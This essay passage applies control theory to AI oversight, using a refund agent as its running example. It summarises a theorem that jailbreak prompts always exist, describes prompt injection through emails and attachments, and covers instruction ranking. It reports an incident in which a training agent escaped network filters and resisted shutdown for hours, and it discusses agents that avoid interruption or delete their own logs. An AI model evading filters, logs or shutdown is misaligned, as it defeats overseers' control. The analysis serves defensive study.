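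They give four requirements for being in control:

- Whoever is in control must be able to set goals and change them later.
- There must be a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- The system must have enough capacity to deal with what goes wrong, which they call requisite variety.
- The goals of the system's parts must fit well enough with the main goal.

Their example of a delivery company is a good argument for this approach. The company can't steer its drivers' vehicles, but it doesn't need to, because it can set routes and schedules and offer a bonus for meeting a target. If bad weather closes a road, it can send the goods another way or cancel the delivery. In Kalman's theory, the target comes from outside, and the equation x′ = Ax + Bu doesn't describe people giving up one target for another.

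The drivers also have their own goals. If the company gives them more freedom, they can deal with more surprises but also do more things it doesn't want. The shoe company faces the same choice with its refund agent. If the agent can pay out at most €50 by itself, it has to ask the manager about every €80 pair of boots. A limit of €1,000 would let it handle nearly every complaint, but each mistake could cost far more.

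The definition also has the advantage of covering cases in which people lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues mention courts overwhelmed with AI-generated fake evidence. Every AI system involved might be doing exactly what its user asked, so an engineer who studied only whether users could control their systems would find nothing wrong.

### Whether the definition can be measured

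Chin and colleagues deliberately don't say how plausible a goal must be or how reliably someone must achieve it. They leave both to the context and to whoever sets the goal.

This isn't much of an obstacle once someone has set a goal. Suppose the shoe company wants more than 99% of refunds to go to the right customer, and it checks 300 randomly chosen refunds and finds no mistakes. An agent that got 1% of refunds wrong would pass this check only about 5% of the time, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. The company can therefore be fairly confident that it is meeting its goal, as long as future complaints resemble past ones.

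Comparing two companies is harder, because another shop might consider 90% reliable enough. Chin and colleagues describe control as a function that takes a goal and a system for achieving it and returns "yes" or "no". Someone is in control if all their combinations of goals and systems get a "yes". A company that keeps missing its 99% goal could therefore regain control by lowering the goal to 90%, without fixing anything. Chin and colleagues might answer that this threatens a higher-level goal, such as making a profit, and they do count replacing good goals with worse ones as a way to lose control. But the company could lower its profit goal too, so at some point an outsider has to judge which goals matter.

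Under this definition, control depends on the chance of success, not on whether the goal is achieved in the end. A company whose agent is right 99% of the time is still in control on the day a refund goes wrong. A manager who decides ten complaints by tossing a coin is not in control, even if all ten decisions turn out to be right.

It separates control from power less completely. A pensioner who wants a tidy garden and a billionaire who wants a shipping company may both be in control, although the billionaire is far more powerful. In control theory's terms, the billionaire has a larger reachable set, and each has picked a goal within their own set. But Chin and colleagues also define control of a particular goal as having a system available that would reliably achieve it, which is hard to distinguish from having the power to achieve it.

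The definition also differs from human controllability because it doesn't require anyone to be able to stop the AI. If the refund agent reliably does what the company wants, the company may be in control even without a stop button. Chin and colleagues accept this, and say that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. This becomes a problem if the company changes its refund policy and the agent keeps applying the old one. A cautious manager would want to know beforehand whether the agent can be redirected.

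### Four-fifths of the genes, or five of them

Perrier cites work on controlling networks to support the claim that control theory can handle complex systems. Researchers in that field had already tried to extend Kalman's test to biology, with mixed results.

In *Controllability of complex networks*, Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) asked how many parts of a network someone has to drive directly to control all of it. One kind they studied was the gene regulatory network, in which each node is a gene and each link means that one gene affects another's activity. Biologists often know which genes affect which, but not how strongly, so they can't fill in the matrix A.

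*Structural controllability*, an idea from the 1970s, gets around this by treating each link's strength as an unknown nonzero number. If some choice of strengths passes Kalman's rank test, almost every choice does. This is because the test depends on whether certain polynomials in the strengths are zero, and a polynomial that isn't zero everywhere is zero only in exceptional cases.

Liu and colleagues proved that a simple rule gives the minimum number of inputs. The rule is to pick as many links as possible so that no two start at the same node or end at the same node. Each node that no picked link points to is called a driver node and needs its own input. If one gene regulates two others, both links start at the same gene, so only one can be picked, which leaves two of the three genes as driver nodes. Like the furnace that heats two identical rooms, a single input to the first gene can only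 move the other two in a fixed proportion.

The share of driver nodes was between 75% and 97% in four gene regulatory networks, from yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, and between 1% and 4% in four networks of people within organisations. In the network from a manufacturing company, one person out of 77 was the only driver node needed. Liu and colleagues concluded that gene networks were hard to control fully, and that a few individuals could in principle control several of the social networks.

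When the paper came out, MIT News reported that Slotine saw the reprogramming of adult cells as one possible application. Laboratories had already been reprogramming cells for years, with very few inputs. Müller and Schuppert (2011), in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, pointed out that one to five transcription factors, proteins that turn genes on or off, were enough to turn one type of mammalian cell into another. That is at most five genes out of about 30,000, whereas 80% would be 24,000, though the comparison is rough because the 80% came from yeast and bacteria. They argued that so few are enough because genes act in large groups, so five to fifteen overall patterns of activity describe most of the cell types biologists observe. They suggested requiring control only over biologically possible states.

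Liu and colleagues replied that reprogramming moves a cell from one stable state to another, which is much less than full control. In the three-gene example, one input to the first gene is enough if the relative activity of the other two doesn't matter. This is a fair answer, but it also means that their 80% figure is a poor measure of how hard it is to reprogram a cell.

They also conceded that the 80% depended on very incomplete maps of which genes affect which. In their formulas, the share of driver nodes falls exponentially as the average number of links per node rises. If finishing the maps revealed ten times as many links, the share would fall from 0.8 to 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. Genes that regulate themselves would reduce it further, and nonlinear behaviour might too.

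### The effect of one missing term

Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011), in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*, found a bigger problem with the model that Liu and colleagues used. In that model, a node's activity stays the same unless another node or an input changes it, but proteins in a real cell break down by themselves.

Adding this decay puts a term −px in each node's equation, which amounts to a link from the node to itself. No two of these self-links share a starting node or an end node, and together they point to every node. Under the rule, any network then needs only one input, although that input may have to act on many nodes at once.

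The proof is short. Connect one input to every node, set all the links between nodes to zero and give each node a different decay rate p. Each node then follows the equation

x′ = −px + u

with its own value of p. This system passes the rank test because the rates differ, and if one choice of strengths passes, almost every choice does. With two nodes, it is the pair of almost identical rooms with a shared heater, where moving the temperatures in opposite directions took about 80,000 times as much energy as moving them together.

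Cowan and colleagues themselves call the conclusion that one input is enough "neither reasonable nor practical" for real networks. They argue that nearly every system is controllable in the strict sense, so it is more useful to ask whether a system is almost uncontrollable, for example with the Gramian. They admit that leaving out decay can be reasonable if someone steers the network much faster than its nodes decay. But structural controllability can't represent slow decay, because it only distinguishes zero terms from nonzero ones.

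Other modelling choices matter too. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) describes a model in which the changing quantities belong to the links instead of the nodes. In that model, gene regulatory networks are particularly easy to control.

### Which states need to be reachable

*Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics* (Zañudo, Yang and Albert, 2016) changed both the model and the targets. Its method covers nonlinear networks with decay and steers them only to *attractors*, the states or cycles a network settles into by itself. In a gene network, attractors correspond to cell types.

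The method works by breaking feedback loops, which can keep a network in one attractor rather than another. For example, gene A might affect gene B, which affects gene A in turn. The controller chooses at least one node from every loop and forces the chosen nodes to behave as they would in the wanted attractor. It must also set any nodes that receive no links, since nothing else in the network can change them. The remaining nodes then respond to the nodes that link to them and settle into the same attractor. The method works for any equations of the general type it assumes.

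By this method, a controller has to force only 1% to 18% of the nodes in gene regulatory networks, compared with 75% to 96% under structural controllability. Networks of people within organisations looked extremely easy to control in the earlier study, but this method requires controlling more than half of their nodes, so the order of difficulty is reversed. Zañudo and colleagues warn against applying either method to situations that don't match its assumptions.

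The number of targets also matters. Borriello and Daniels (2021), in *The basis of easy controllability in Boolean networks*, studied 49 models of biological networks in which each node is either on or off. On average, the number of nodes a controller had to force was close to the base-2 logarithm of the number of attractors (the states or cycles a network can settle into). A network with 8 attractors would need about three forced nodes, and one with 1,024 would need about ten. This makes sense if forcing one node rules out about half of the remaining attractors.

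But a map of the links isn't always enough to find the right nodes. *Control of complex networks requires both structure and dynamics* (Gates and Rocha, 2016) tested structural controllability and another method based only on links, and found that the methods sometimes gave too many control nodes and sometimes too few.

This history supports part of each side's argument about AI. The mathematics became useful for reprogramming cells only after biologists had said which states they wanted to reach, as Chin and colleagues would expect. Similarly, a proof that prompts can't produce every possible activation pattern in a refund agent wouldn't show the manager whether the agent can be kept from overpaying. But once biologists had chosen the states, the mathematics gave definite and fairly small numbers, the kind of result Perrier hopes for.

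Equations for an AI system could also leave out something important, like the missing decay term. Perrier's toy model rightly leaves out decay, since a model's weights don't fade by themselves, but leaving out the prompt could matter as much as leaving out decay did for genes. Biologists could tell that something was wrong with the 80% figure because cells had already been reprogrammed with a few factors. The shoe company would need a similar check on any proof that its agent is under control, such as a few hundred test complaints, including some from people paid to try to cheat it.

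## What "some input exists" leaves out: reliability, cost and who supplies it

Kalman's definition and its language-model versions require only that a suitable input exists. They don't cover whether the same input will work tomorrow with a different customer, what resources it requires, or who is allowed to use it.

### One instruction for every customer

Suppose one customer's boots have split, and another wants to swap a size 41 for a size 42. The standing instruction "Offer a refund" suits the customer with the split boots, and "Offer an exchange" suits the other. For every customer there is an instruction that works, but neither instruction works for every customer. The two claims differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is":

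- For every starting text, there is a prompt that leads to the wanted output.
- There is a prompt that, for every starting text, leads to the wanted output.

Even if each customer has a prompt that works for them, there may be no single prompt that works for all of them. Most results on prompt controllability, including those of Bhargava and colleagues and of Cheng and colleagues, allow a different prompt for each starting text. The shoe company, however, has to write its standing instructions, usually called a system prompt, before any customer writes in.

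The gap can be large. Suppose the company tests 20 system prompts on 1,000 old emails. Each email might have at least one prompt that produces the right reply, while the best single prompt gets only 930 right. The model is then fully controllable on these emails in the "some input exists" sense, but if the company uses the best prompt to answer 500 emails a day, about 35 customers a day will get a wrong answer.

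Control theory has the same problem. The cart on its level track moves one metre if the motor pushes for a second and then brakes for a second. If the cart starts 20 centimetres further along, the same input leaves it 20 centimetres too far. No fixed input can bring two different starting states of a system x′ = Ax + Bu to the same state at the same time. When two copies of the system receive the same input, the input terms cancel and the difference d between their states follows d′ = Ad. After a time t the difference is e^(At)d(0), which is nonzero whenever d(0) is nonzero, because e^(At) has an inverse.

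The difference can shrink by itself, though. If two identical heated houses start at 15°C and 20°C and run their furnaces on the same schedule, they will be 1.7 degrees apart after ten hours and 0.4 degrees apart after a day. For the cart, engineers use feedback, which works from every starting point because the force depends on where the cart is.

A system prompt can act as a rule too, even though its wording is fixed, because the model reads it together with the customer's email. "Refund faulty shoes and exchange shoes that don't fit" covers both customers above. It is less clear what the model will do when a customer's boots have split and they want the next pair a size larger, and the company can only find out by testing.

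### How often one steering vector works

Activation steering is a good test of the stronger claim because developers usually add the same vector to the activations for every text. For any single question, a helpful vector almost certainly exists, since adding the right vector can turn any activation pattern into any other. But this doesn't show that one vector helps with all the questions.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested this on Llama2-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behaviour or attitude. For each of 250 questions in a set, they took the activations for the answer that shows the behaviour and subtracted those for the other answer. They averaged these differences to get the set's steering vector, then added it while the model answered 500 new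 questions.

A model gives each answer a score called a logit, and the higher an answer's logit, the more likely the model is to choose it. Braun and colleagues measured how much the vector changed the difference between the wanted answer's logit and the other's. On average the vector moved the model toward the wanted answer, but for about a third of the questions it moved the model away from it. That share ranged from 3% in the best set of questions to 50% in the worst. For many of these questions, subtracting the vector instead of adding it would presumably have helped, so a working input existed, but the developer had no way of knowing which questions needed it.

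The researchers also built the vectors in seven ways, for example with or without sample answers in the prompt. No method was clearly best. Vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in quite different directions but worked about equally well.

How well steering worked depended more on whether the activation differences for the questions in a set pointed in similar directions. Suppose two questions have activation differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their average is (2, 0), which is only 27 degrees away from each. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0), which is 72 degrees away from each and represents neither well. Braun and colleagues found that steering had larger and more consistent effects in sets where the differences lined up with their average. A follow-up, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), attributes the unreliability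 mainly to inconsistent directions rather than inconsistent sizes. Making the vector stronger is therefore unlikely to fix the problem, and could make steering worse on questions where it already pushes the model the wrong way.

A developer can partly predict which behaviours will be hard to steer. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) studied six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 3 to 14 billion weights. They tested the models on 38 sets of questions about personality, truthfulness and safety. They used half of each set to build a steering vector and the other half to measure how steeply the logit difference rose as they increased the vector's strength.

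Their best predictor of steerability was a signal-to-noise ratio, which is the squared distance between the average activations of the two kinds of answer, divided by the total variance within the two groups. With a single activation, if the averages are 2 apart and each group has a variance of 1, the ratio is 4/(1 + 1), or 2. If each group has a variance of 4, the ratio drops to 0.5. Across all the models and sets, the ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76, so it accounts for about 58% of the variation in steerability.

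To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations in which they knew the true direction of the behaviour. In these, the ratio had a correlation of 0.91 with how well the computed vector matched that direction. They acknowledge that they have shown only correlations, and only for multiple-choice questions. Their measure of steerability also averages over each set, so the vector may still backfire on some questions even when the behaviour scores well.

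Results also vary between models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Many of the models showed no improvement and some got worse, although the original studies had reported success on a handful of models.

### A controllability that depends on average drivers

Car engineers use "controllability" in a sense that includes reliability. ISO 26262, *Road vehicles*, covers the safety of electronic systems in mass-produced vehicles. Engineers applying it consider what happens when such a system fails, for example when a car suddenly brakes by itself on a motorway. The consultancy Kugler Maag explains that controllability concerns how far the people in danger can still avoid injury by reacting in time. The person reacting is usually the driver, but can also be a pedestrian who jumps out of the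 way.

The standard has four controllability classes, from C0 to C3, and a higher number means the situation is harder to control. EE World's *What are ASILs and how do they work* defines controllability as the relative likelihood that a typical driver can act to prevent injury. Engineers combine the controllability class with the severity of the possible injuries and how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous to determine how strict the safety requirements are.

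This definition can give a very different answer from Kalman's. If a car's steering assistance cuts out in a bend at 100 kilometres an hour, some movement of the wheel may well keep the car on the road. A computer could calculate it and a racing driver might manage it. The existence of that movement is enough for Kalman, but a car engineer would still class the fault as hard to control if most ordinary drivers would go off the road.

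Kugler Maag points out that somebody has to decide who counts as an ordinary driver. The standard doesn't cover special vehicles with systems designed for drivers with disabilities, whose abilities might differ a lot from the average. Measuring the success rate also takes more people than one might expect. If 20 drivers try a fault in a simulator and all of them cope, the true success rate could still be as low as 86%, meaning one driver in seven might crash, because 0.86²⁰ is about 5%.

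The shoe company could use the same approach for its stop button. It would ask what share of its managers, on an ordinary shift, stop a faulty agent before it pays out more than €1,000, rather than just whether a manager can stop it. A few surprise drills would give a rough answer.

### Energy, words and reaction time

An input can be reliable and still require too much energy or time. In control theory, engineers can usually trade one for the other. Halving the time for the cart's one-metre trip takes eight times the energy, but a strong enough motor can meet any deadline.

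The cost of a prompt depends on its length and how often the model reads it. If the company's system prompt has 2,000 tokens and the agent answers 500 emails a day, the model reads a million tokens of instructions a day. Finding the prompt can take more computation than using it. Linear control theory has a formula for the input that uses the least energy, but Bhargava and colleagues had to search for each prompt, and a manager can't use a prompt until someone has found it.

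People are harder to speed up. A driver at 120 kilometres an hour who takes a second and a half to start braking travels 50 metres first, however good the brakes are. People who supervise AI can take much longer to react, because they first have to find out what is going on.

*OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an example from September 2026. An agent in training used a gap in OpenAI's network filters to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed. Staff could still end the training run by hand, but they didn't do so until about two and a half hours after the alert.

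OpenAI has since built its halt system, which takes at most 35 seconds to act on a stop order. To see what that means for a fast agent, suppose an agent performs four actions a second, such as changing records in a database. Suppose also that the alert and the acknowledgement take as long as they did in September, and that the staff member then orders a stop immediately:

| Stage | Time | Actions by the agent |
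|---|---|---|
| From the first wrong action to the alert | 12 minutes | 2,880 |
| From the alert to the stop order | 3 minutes | 720 |
| From the stop order to the halt | 35 seconds | 140 |
| Total | 15 minutes 35 seconds | 3,740 |

As with the wrong refunds in the earlier example, most of the harm comes before the stop order, and less than 4% of the actions happen in the last 35 seconds. If stopping the agent took two and a half hours from the alert, as it did in September, the total would be 38,880 actions. If the company runs 50 copies of the agent and they all go wrong together, there would be 50 times as many actions in each case, including 7,000 in the last 35 seconds.

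The number of actions an agent takes after a stop order is its speed multiplied by the whole delay, so a company can also reduce that number by slowing the agent down. If halting the agent takes 35 seconds and the company can tolerate at most ten wrong payments in that time, the agent can make no more than one payment every 3.5 seconds.

Another option is to hold each payment for 20 minutes. Given the delays in the table, the manager could cancel every wrong payment, and hardly any customer would notice a refund taking 20 minutes longer. But holding an action doesn't work when the agent needs the result to continue, as when it looks up an order.

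### When a stranger supplies the input

In Kalman's equation, the term Bu has the same effect whoever chooses u. That is rarely a problem for a cart in a factory, where few people can get at the motor. A refund agent, however, reads messages from anyone with an email address. If some prompt makes it write a certain reply, a stranger who finds that prompt can get the reply too. If the agent also reads web pages or attached documents, the stranger may be able to put the prompt in one of those instead of writing to the agent.

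The stranger has an advantage because the company's system prompt must hold up against every email, while the stranger needs only one email that gets around it and can keep trying. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent attempts is 63%. However, the company could notice what is happening after the first few hundred attempts.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, a prompt that gets around a model's training always exists. They give every sentence a score for some behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good. They then write the model as a mixture of two parts:

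P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

P is the probability the model gives to a text. One can picture the model as two writers, a rude one (P₋) and a polite one (P₊), with a chance α that the rude one writes the whole text. Safety training makes α very small.

A prompt is evidence about which of them is writing. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the rude one is at work after a prompt s are

α/(1 − α) × P₋(s)/P₊(s)

So a prompt raises the odds if the rude writer would be much more likely than the other writer to produce it. The theorem assumes that the two writers never become too similar. However long the text already is, each further sentence from the rude writer must raise the log-odds of P₋ over P₊ by at least β on average. After n sentences the odds have grown by a factor of about e^(βn), which eventually makes up for any α above zero, however small.

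It also assumes that the rude writer's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. Then for any ε above zero there is a prompt of length

(1/β) × (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

in sentences, after which the average score of the model's next sentence is below γ + ε.

From experiments with Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues suggest values of 18 to 30 for log(1/α) and 5 to 20 for β. With 20 and 10, and ε = 0.05, the formula gives (20 + 3.0 + 1.4)/10 = 2.4, so three sentences are enough, even though the rude writer starts with a weight of about one in 500 million. Training that made this weight a million times smaller would add only 1.4 sentences. When they tested a safety-trained model, Llama 2 13B chat, its behaviour deteriorated after roughly three sentences, about the length they had estimated.

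Common defences also offer limited protection. A system prompt that asks for good behaviour raises the bound in proportion to its length, but in the experiment it delayed the deterioration by only about one sentence. The model's polite replies during a conversation also counteract the user's text, so the user needs more text in total. If the company's software generated 1,000 replies and sent only the best one, the bound would rise by log(1,000)/β, or about 0.7 sentences when β is 10.

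Safety training may have a drawback. The estimated β was a fifth as large in the version of the model without it. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that this training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to tell apart from good behaviour, and therefore easier to bring out.

### How far the theorem reaches

Any probability distribution can be split into parts, so assuming a mixture is harmless, but the assumptions about the rude part are much stronger. Suppose a model insults the customer in one sentence out of a thousand, at random and regardless of what came before. No prompt can make the insults more frequent, even though their probability is above zero. The theorem doesn't apply to this model, because a part that kept insulting people would produce long runs of insults, and the model's own chance of such a run shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The theorem applies only if the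 model contains something like a persistent rude character. This is plausible, since language models imitate the text they are given, but nobody can isolate P₋ in a real model, so Wolf and colleagues had to use another model as a stand-in.

The theorem also covers only the next sentence from a model with fixed weights. It gives no estimate of how long someone without access to P₋ would need to find the prompt, and it doesn't cover anything outside the model, such as a payment service that blocks large refunds.

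*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) proves that, for some specially constructed models, no filter that screens prompts before they reach the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones in a reasonable time. The proofs need standard assumptions from cryptography, such as the existence of functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and one proof gives the model a secret key that it shares with whoever writes the harmful prompts. The result rules out a filter that works for every model, but a filter for the shoe company's ordinary model might still work quite well.

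*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) is closer to the refund agent's problem. It proves that if a model represents instructions and other text in the same way, as lists of numbers in a common space, no mechanism inside the model's own processing can separate the two perfectly. Training can make the model better at separating them on average, but it can't guarantee anything about the worst case.

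*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates the best possible trade-off between how much people like a model's replies and how far the model has moved from its original version. Picking the best of several replies comes close to this optimum, but this result is about average replies. By Wolf and colleagues' calculation, the same method hardly protects against someone who is looking for a bad reply.

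These proofs fit what users have seen in practice. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) concludes that there is no fail-safe or universal defence against prompts written to get around a model's training.

### Ranking instructions by source

Developers try to limit what strangers can do by training models to rank instructions by where they come from. Software marks where each text starts and who supplied it. In a typical ranking, the rules of the model's maker come first, then the system prompt of the company that uses the model, and then the user's messages. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. Text that the model only looks up or opens, such as a web page or an attached document, has no authority, and the model should treat any instructions in it as information.

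If the company's system prompt forbids refunds above the price of the order, a customer who asks for a €500 refund on €80 boots should get at most €80. If the same customer asks for a reply in French, the agent should give one, because nothing in the system prompt conflicts with that. If an attached document contains an instruction to refund every order since January, the agent may mention it to the manager but shouldn't follow it.

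The ranking applies to channels rather than people. If the manager writes to the agent from a private email address, the agent should treat the message like any customer's. Someone who steals the password to the manager's account gets the manager's rank.

Ranking also helps only when instructions conflict. "Please send the refund to my new account" may be honest or fraudulent, and if the system prompt doesn't mention new accounts, the request conflicts with nothing. The model has to learn the ranking in training, and it reads the system prompt, the email and the markers separating them as one list of tokens. The inseparability theorem therefore gives a reason to expect occasional mistakes, however good the training is.

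A careful company would therefore add limits that don't depend on the model. The payment service could refuse any refund that exceeds the price of the order or goes to an account other than the one that paid. A stranger who could make the agent write anything could then get back no more than the price of their own order, though they could still make it write an embarrassing email.

### A large reachable set for the owner and a small one for everyone else

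A reachable set depends on the permitted inputs, so the manager and the customer can have different reachable sets for the same agent. The company might want its manager to be able to bring a refund to any amount from €0 to €1,000, and the customer with the €80 boots to be able to reach only €0 and €80. Owners generally want a large reachable set for themselves and a small one for others. This is hard to achieve by making the model better at following all instructions, because that gives strangers more control too. The company has to make the model better at recognising whose instructions it is receiving, or give strangers fewer channels.

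The company could estimate both sets with the sampling method of Cheng and colleagues, once with messages that its own staff might send and once with messages from customers. Missing an output matters much more in the customers' set, because a thief may find it first, whereas missing one in the staff's set only makes the company underestimate its own agent. The method looks only for outputs that at least a given share of sampled messages produce, such as one in 20. That limit is sensible for staff, who won't try thousands of wordings to get a refund approved, but less so for customers, because a thief might try that many.

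## When the system acts on goals of its own

The thief who tries thousands of emails is an opponent outside the refund agent, but the agent itself may also work against the manager. For example, training may have made it so inclined to finish tasks that it avoids being interrupted. A goal here means a persistent tendency to bring about some result, whether or not the model is aware of it.

Kalman's theory does not account for a system that acts on its own goals, but control theorists have studied systems with a second decision-maker since the 1950s, and some of that work applies quite directly to AI agents.

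### A furnace against an open window

The mathematician Rufus Isaacs developed the theory of differential games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, to study problems such as a missile chasing an aircraft. Two players with opposite aims act on the same system:

x′ = f(x, u, d)

The controller chooses u and the opponent chooses d, each within limits. The controller can guarantee reaching a state only if it can get the system there whatever the opponent does.

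Take the heated house from the first section, again with 5°C outside, and add a housemate who keeps opening a window, which removes up to 2 degrees an hour:

T′ = T − 0.1(T − 5) + 3u − w

The furnace setting u is still between 0 and 1, and the window's effect w is between 0 and 2. Without the housemate, the furnace can bring the house close to 35°C. With the window fully open, holding a temperature T requires 0.1(T − 5) + 2 to be at most 3, so the tenant can't be sure of holding more than 15°C. If the window removed 3 degrees an hour, the limit would be 5°C, the outdoor temperature.

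It also matters who moves first. Suppose the house is at 15°C and the tenant wants it to be exactly 15°C in an hour. If the tenant knows how far the window will be open, the setting u = (1 + w)/3 works for every w. But if the tenant has to set the furnace first, the housemate can choose any final temperature within a 2-degree range. A company that writes one system prompt for all its customers has the same problem, but the tenant also faces an opponent who picks the worst case. The tenant can reduce this disadvantage by adjusting the furnace more often.

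Sometimes the controller's aim is to keep the system out of certain states. To find where this is possible, engineers start with the set of forbidden states and add every state from which the opponent can force the system into that set in one step. They repeat this with the enlarged set until no more states can be added. If the system starts outside the final set, the controller can keep it out of the forbidden states forever.

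Suppose the house must never fall below 12°C. With the furnace at full power and the 2-degree window fully open, a house at temperature T will be at 0.9T + 1.5 in an hour. That is below 12°C only if T is below about 11.7°C, which is already forbidden, so the first round adds nothing to the set. With the 3-degree window, the temperature in an hour is 0.9T + 0.5. The first round then adds every temperature up to 12.8°C, the second goes up to 13.6°C and the third to 14.6°C, until the set includes every temperature the house can have. Even if the house starts at 20°C, the housemate can force it below 12°C in the eighth hour.

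*Impossibility Results in AI*, Brcic and Yampolskiy's 2021 survey of theorems about what AI can't do, similarly defines a catastrophic outcome as a state from which the system can't return to the desired states. Brcic and Yampolskiy write that safety work looks for worst-case guarantees and models them as games against an ideal adversary.

Such a guarantee holds whatever the opponent's motives are, whether the housemate is hostile, careless or wants fresh air. But the tenant has to know whether opening the window can cool the room by 2 degrees or 3, and nobody has an equivalent number for a highly capable AI agent.

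### An agent that must not get write access

In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed a theory of supervisory control for systems that move from one event to the next, such as factory lines. In their theory, a supervisor can block some events, such as a machine starting a new job, but not others, such as the machine breaking down. After each event, the supervisor decides which of the blockable events to allow next, but it can't force any event to happen.

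Let L be the set of all sequences of events that the system could produce, and K the set of sequences that somebody wants to permit. If K contains a sequence, it must also contain every beginning of that sequence. Ramadge and Wonham proved that a supervisor can keep the system to exactly K if and only if

whenever s is in K, e is an unblockable event, and s followed by e is in L, then s followed by e is also in K.

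In other words, no unblockable event may lead from permitted to forbidden behaviour. Confusingly, they call a set K that passes this test "controllable".

Suppose an AI agent maintains a company's software. It can ask for write access to the company's files, and the supervisor can grant or refuse it. Once the agent has write access, it can edit the files, but it can also delete the log of its own actions, and the supervisor can't block either. The company wants to forbid only the deletion, so it first tries permitting every sequence without one:

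| Events so far | Permitted? | Unblockable events that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Agent asks for access | Yes | None that matter |
| Agent asks, supervisor grants | Yes | Edit a file, delete the log |
| Agent asks, supervisor grants, agent deletes the log | No | |

This rule fails the test because it permits the second sequence but forbids the third, which the agent can reach from the second by deleting the log. The supervisor cannot block that deletion, so it must refuse the access beforehand.

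Sometimes the supervisor has to step in even earlier. If an agent automatically gets write access when it joins a project, the supervisor can't block the grant either, so it must keep the agent off the project. This is the same backward calculation as for the cold house.

If K fails the test, there is always a largest part of it that passes, because combining any two sets that pass gives another set that passes. Each sequence in the combined set comes from one of the two original sets, and any unblockable event that follows it leads to another sequence in that same set. So when two rules each permit something the other forbids, the supervisor doesn't have to choose between them and can permit everything that either permits.

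The largest passing set may still be too small to be useful, since an agent without write access can't fix bugs. The company would do better to change what the agent can do, for example by keeping the log on a separate server where the agent has no account. The agent then can't use write access to delete the log, so the supervisor can grant it.

The test does not account for how likely the agent is to delete the log. An agent that would never delete it gets the same refusal as one that would do so immediately. That makes sense if nobody can tell the two apart and a missing log would be a disaster, but it is very restrictive if the log is only a convenience.

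In Ramadge and Wonham's terms, a model's next output is controllable because OpenAI's halt system can block it, but the actions of an ordinary program that the model has already started are not.

### Six clicks and three responses

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, one of the founders of cybernetics, published his law of requisite variety in 1956. A dial with six positions, numbered 0 to 5, can illustrate the law. One click forward from 5 brings the dial back to 0. Someone starts at 0 and turns the dial forward 0 to 5 clicks. A controller then sees the dial's position and tries to return it to 0, also by turning it forward.

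If the controller can turn the dial by any number of clicks, this always works. If it can turn the dial only by 0, 2 or 4 clicks, this works from positions 0, 2 and 4. From the odd positions, the best it can do is always end at the same odd position, say 1. So with three responses, the controller can reduce six possible disturbances to two outcomes, but not to one.

The general argument is short. Suppose that, for any given response, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes. Then each response can produce a particular outcome for only one disturbance. With R responses and Z outcomes, the controller can deal with at most R × Z disturbances. If there are D disturbances, then

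Z ≥ D/R

Some people conclude from this that nobody can control an AI much more capable than its overseers, because it can do many more things than the overseers can respond to. Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey lists the law as proven for perfect information and infinite speed. A real overseer is slower and knows less, so the law, if anything, overstates how much control is possible.

But the argument holds only if no single response can produce the same outcome for different disturbances. If the dial has a reset button that returns it to 0 from any position, one response is enough for all six disturbances. A working off switch is like that button because it stops an agent whatever the agent is doing. Ashby's law is therefore a serious limit for a manager who wants to correct every wrong refund individually, but much less so for one who only wants the refunds to stop. The off switch does have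 to work, though, and the agent may try to disable it.

Yampolskiy also uses two related arguments from cybernetics. The first, quoted from Ashby, is that a regulator that responds only to errors can't be perfect. If a thermostat always kept the error at exactly zero, it would get no information about the weather and couldn't respond to it. This is true, but a thermostat that lets the temperature vary by half a degree still keeps a house warm enough for most people.

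The second is a theorem by Roger Conant and Ashby, which Yampolskiy takes to mean that an effective regulator must contain a model of the system it regulates. If so, people might have to understand a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) before they could control it. But Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the theorem applies only to optimal regulators, and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal.

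### The order "Disobey!"

Yampolskiy's main claim is that people can't be 100% certain of having both complete control of an advanced AI and complete safety. He argues this by going through the four kinds of control, from an AI that follows orders literally to one that makes every decision itself.

He argues against literal obedience by imagining someone ordering the AI to "Disobey!" If the AI obeys, it is disobeying, and if it disobeys, it is not following the order, so either way there is an order it fails to follow. He models the argument on the liar paradox ("This sentence is false") and on Gödel's proof that some mathematical statements are unprovable.

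The logic is fine, but it shows only that no system can follow every sentence that has the form of an order. An army recruit can't obey "Disobey!" either, but armies still function. The manager's order to the refund agent, "Stop", isn't paradoxical. If the agent were told "Disobey!", it could reply that the order makes no sense. That wouldn't put it out of control under ISO/IEC's definition, which counts only failures to carry out feasible instructions.

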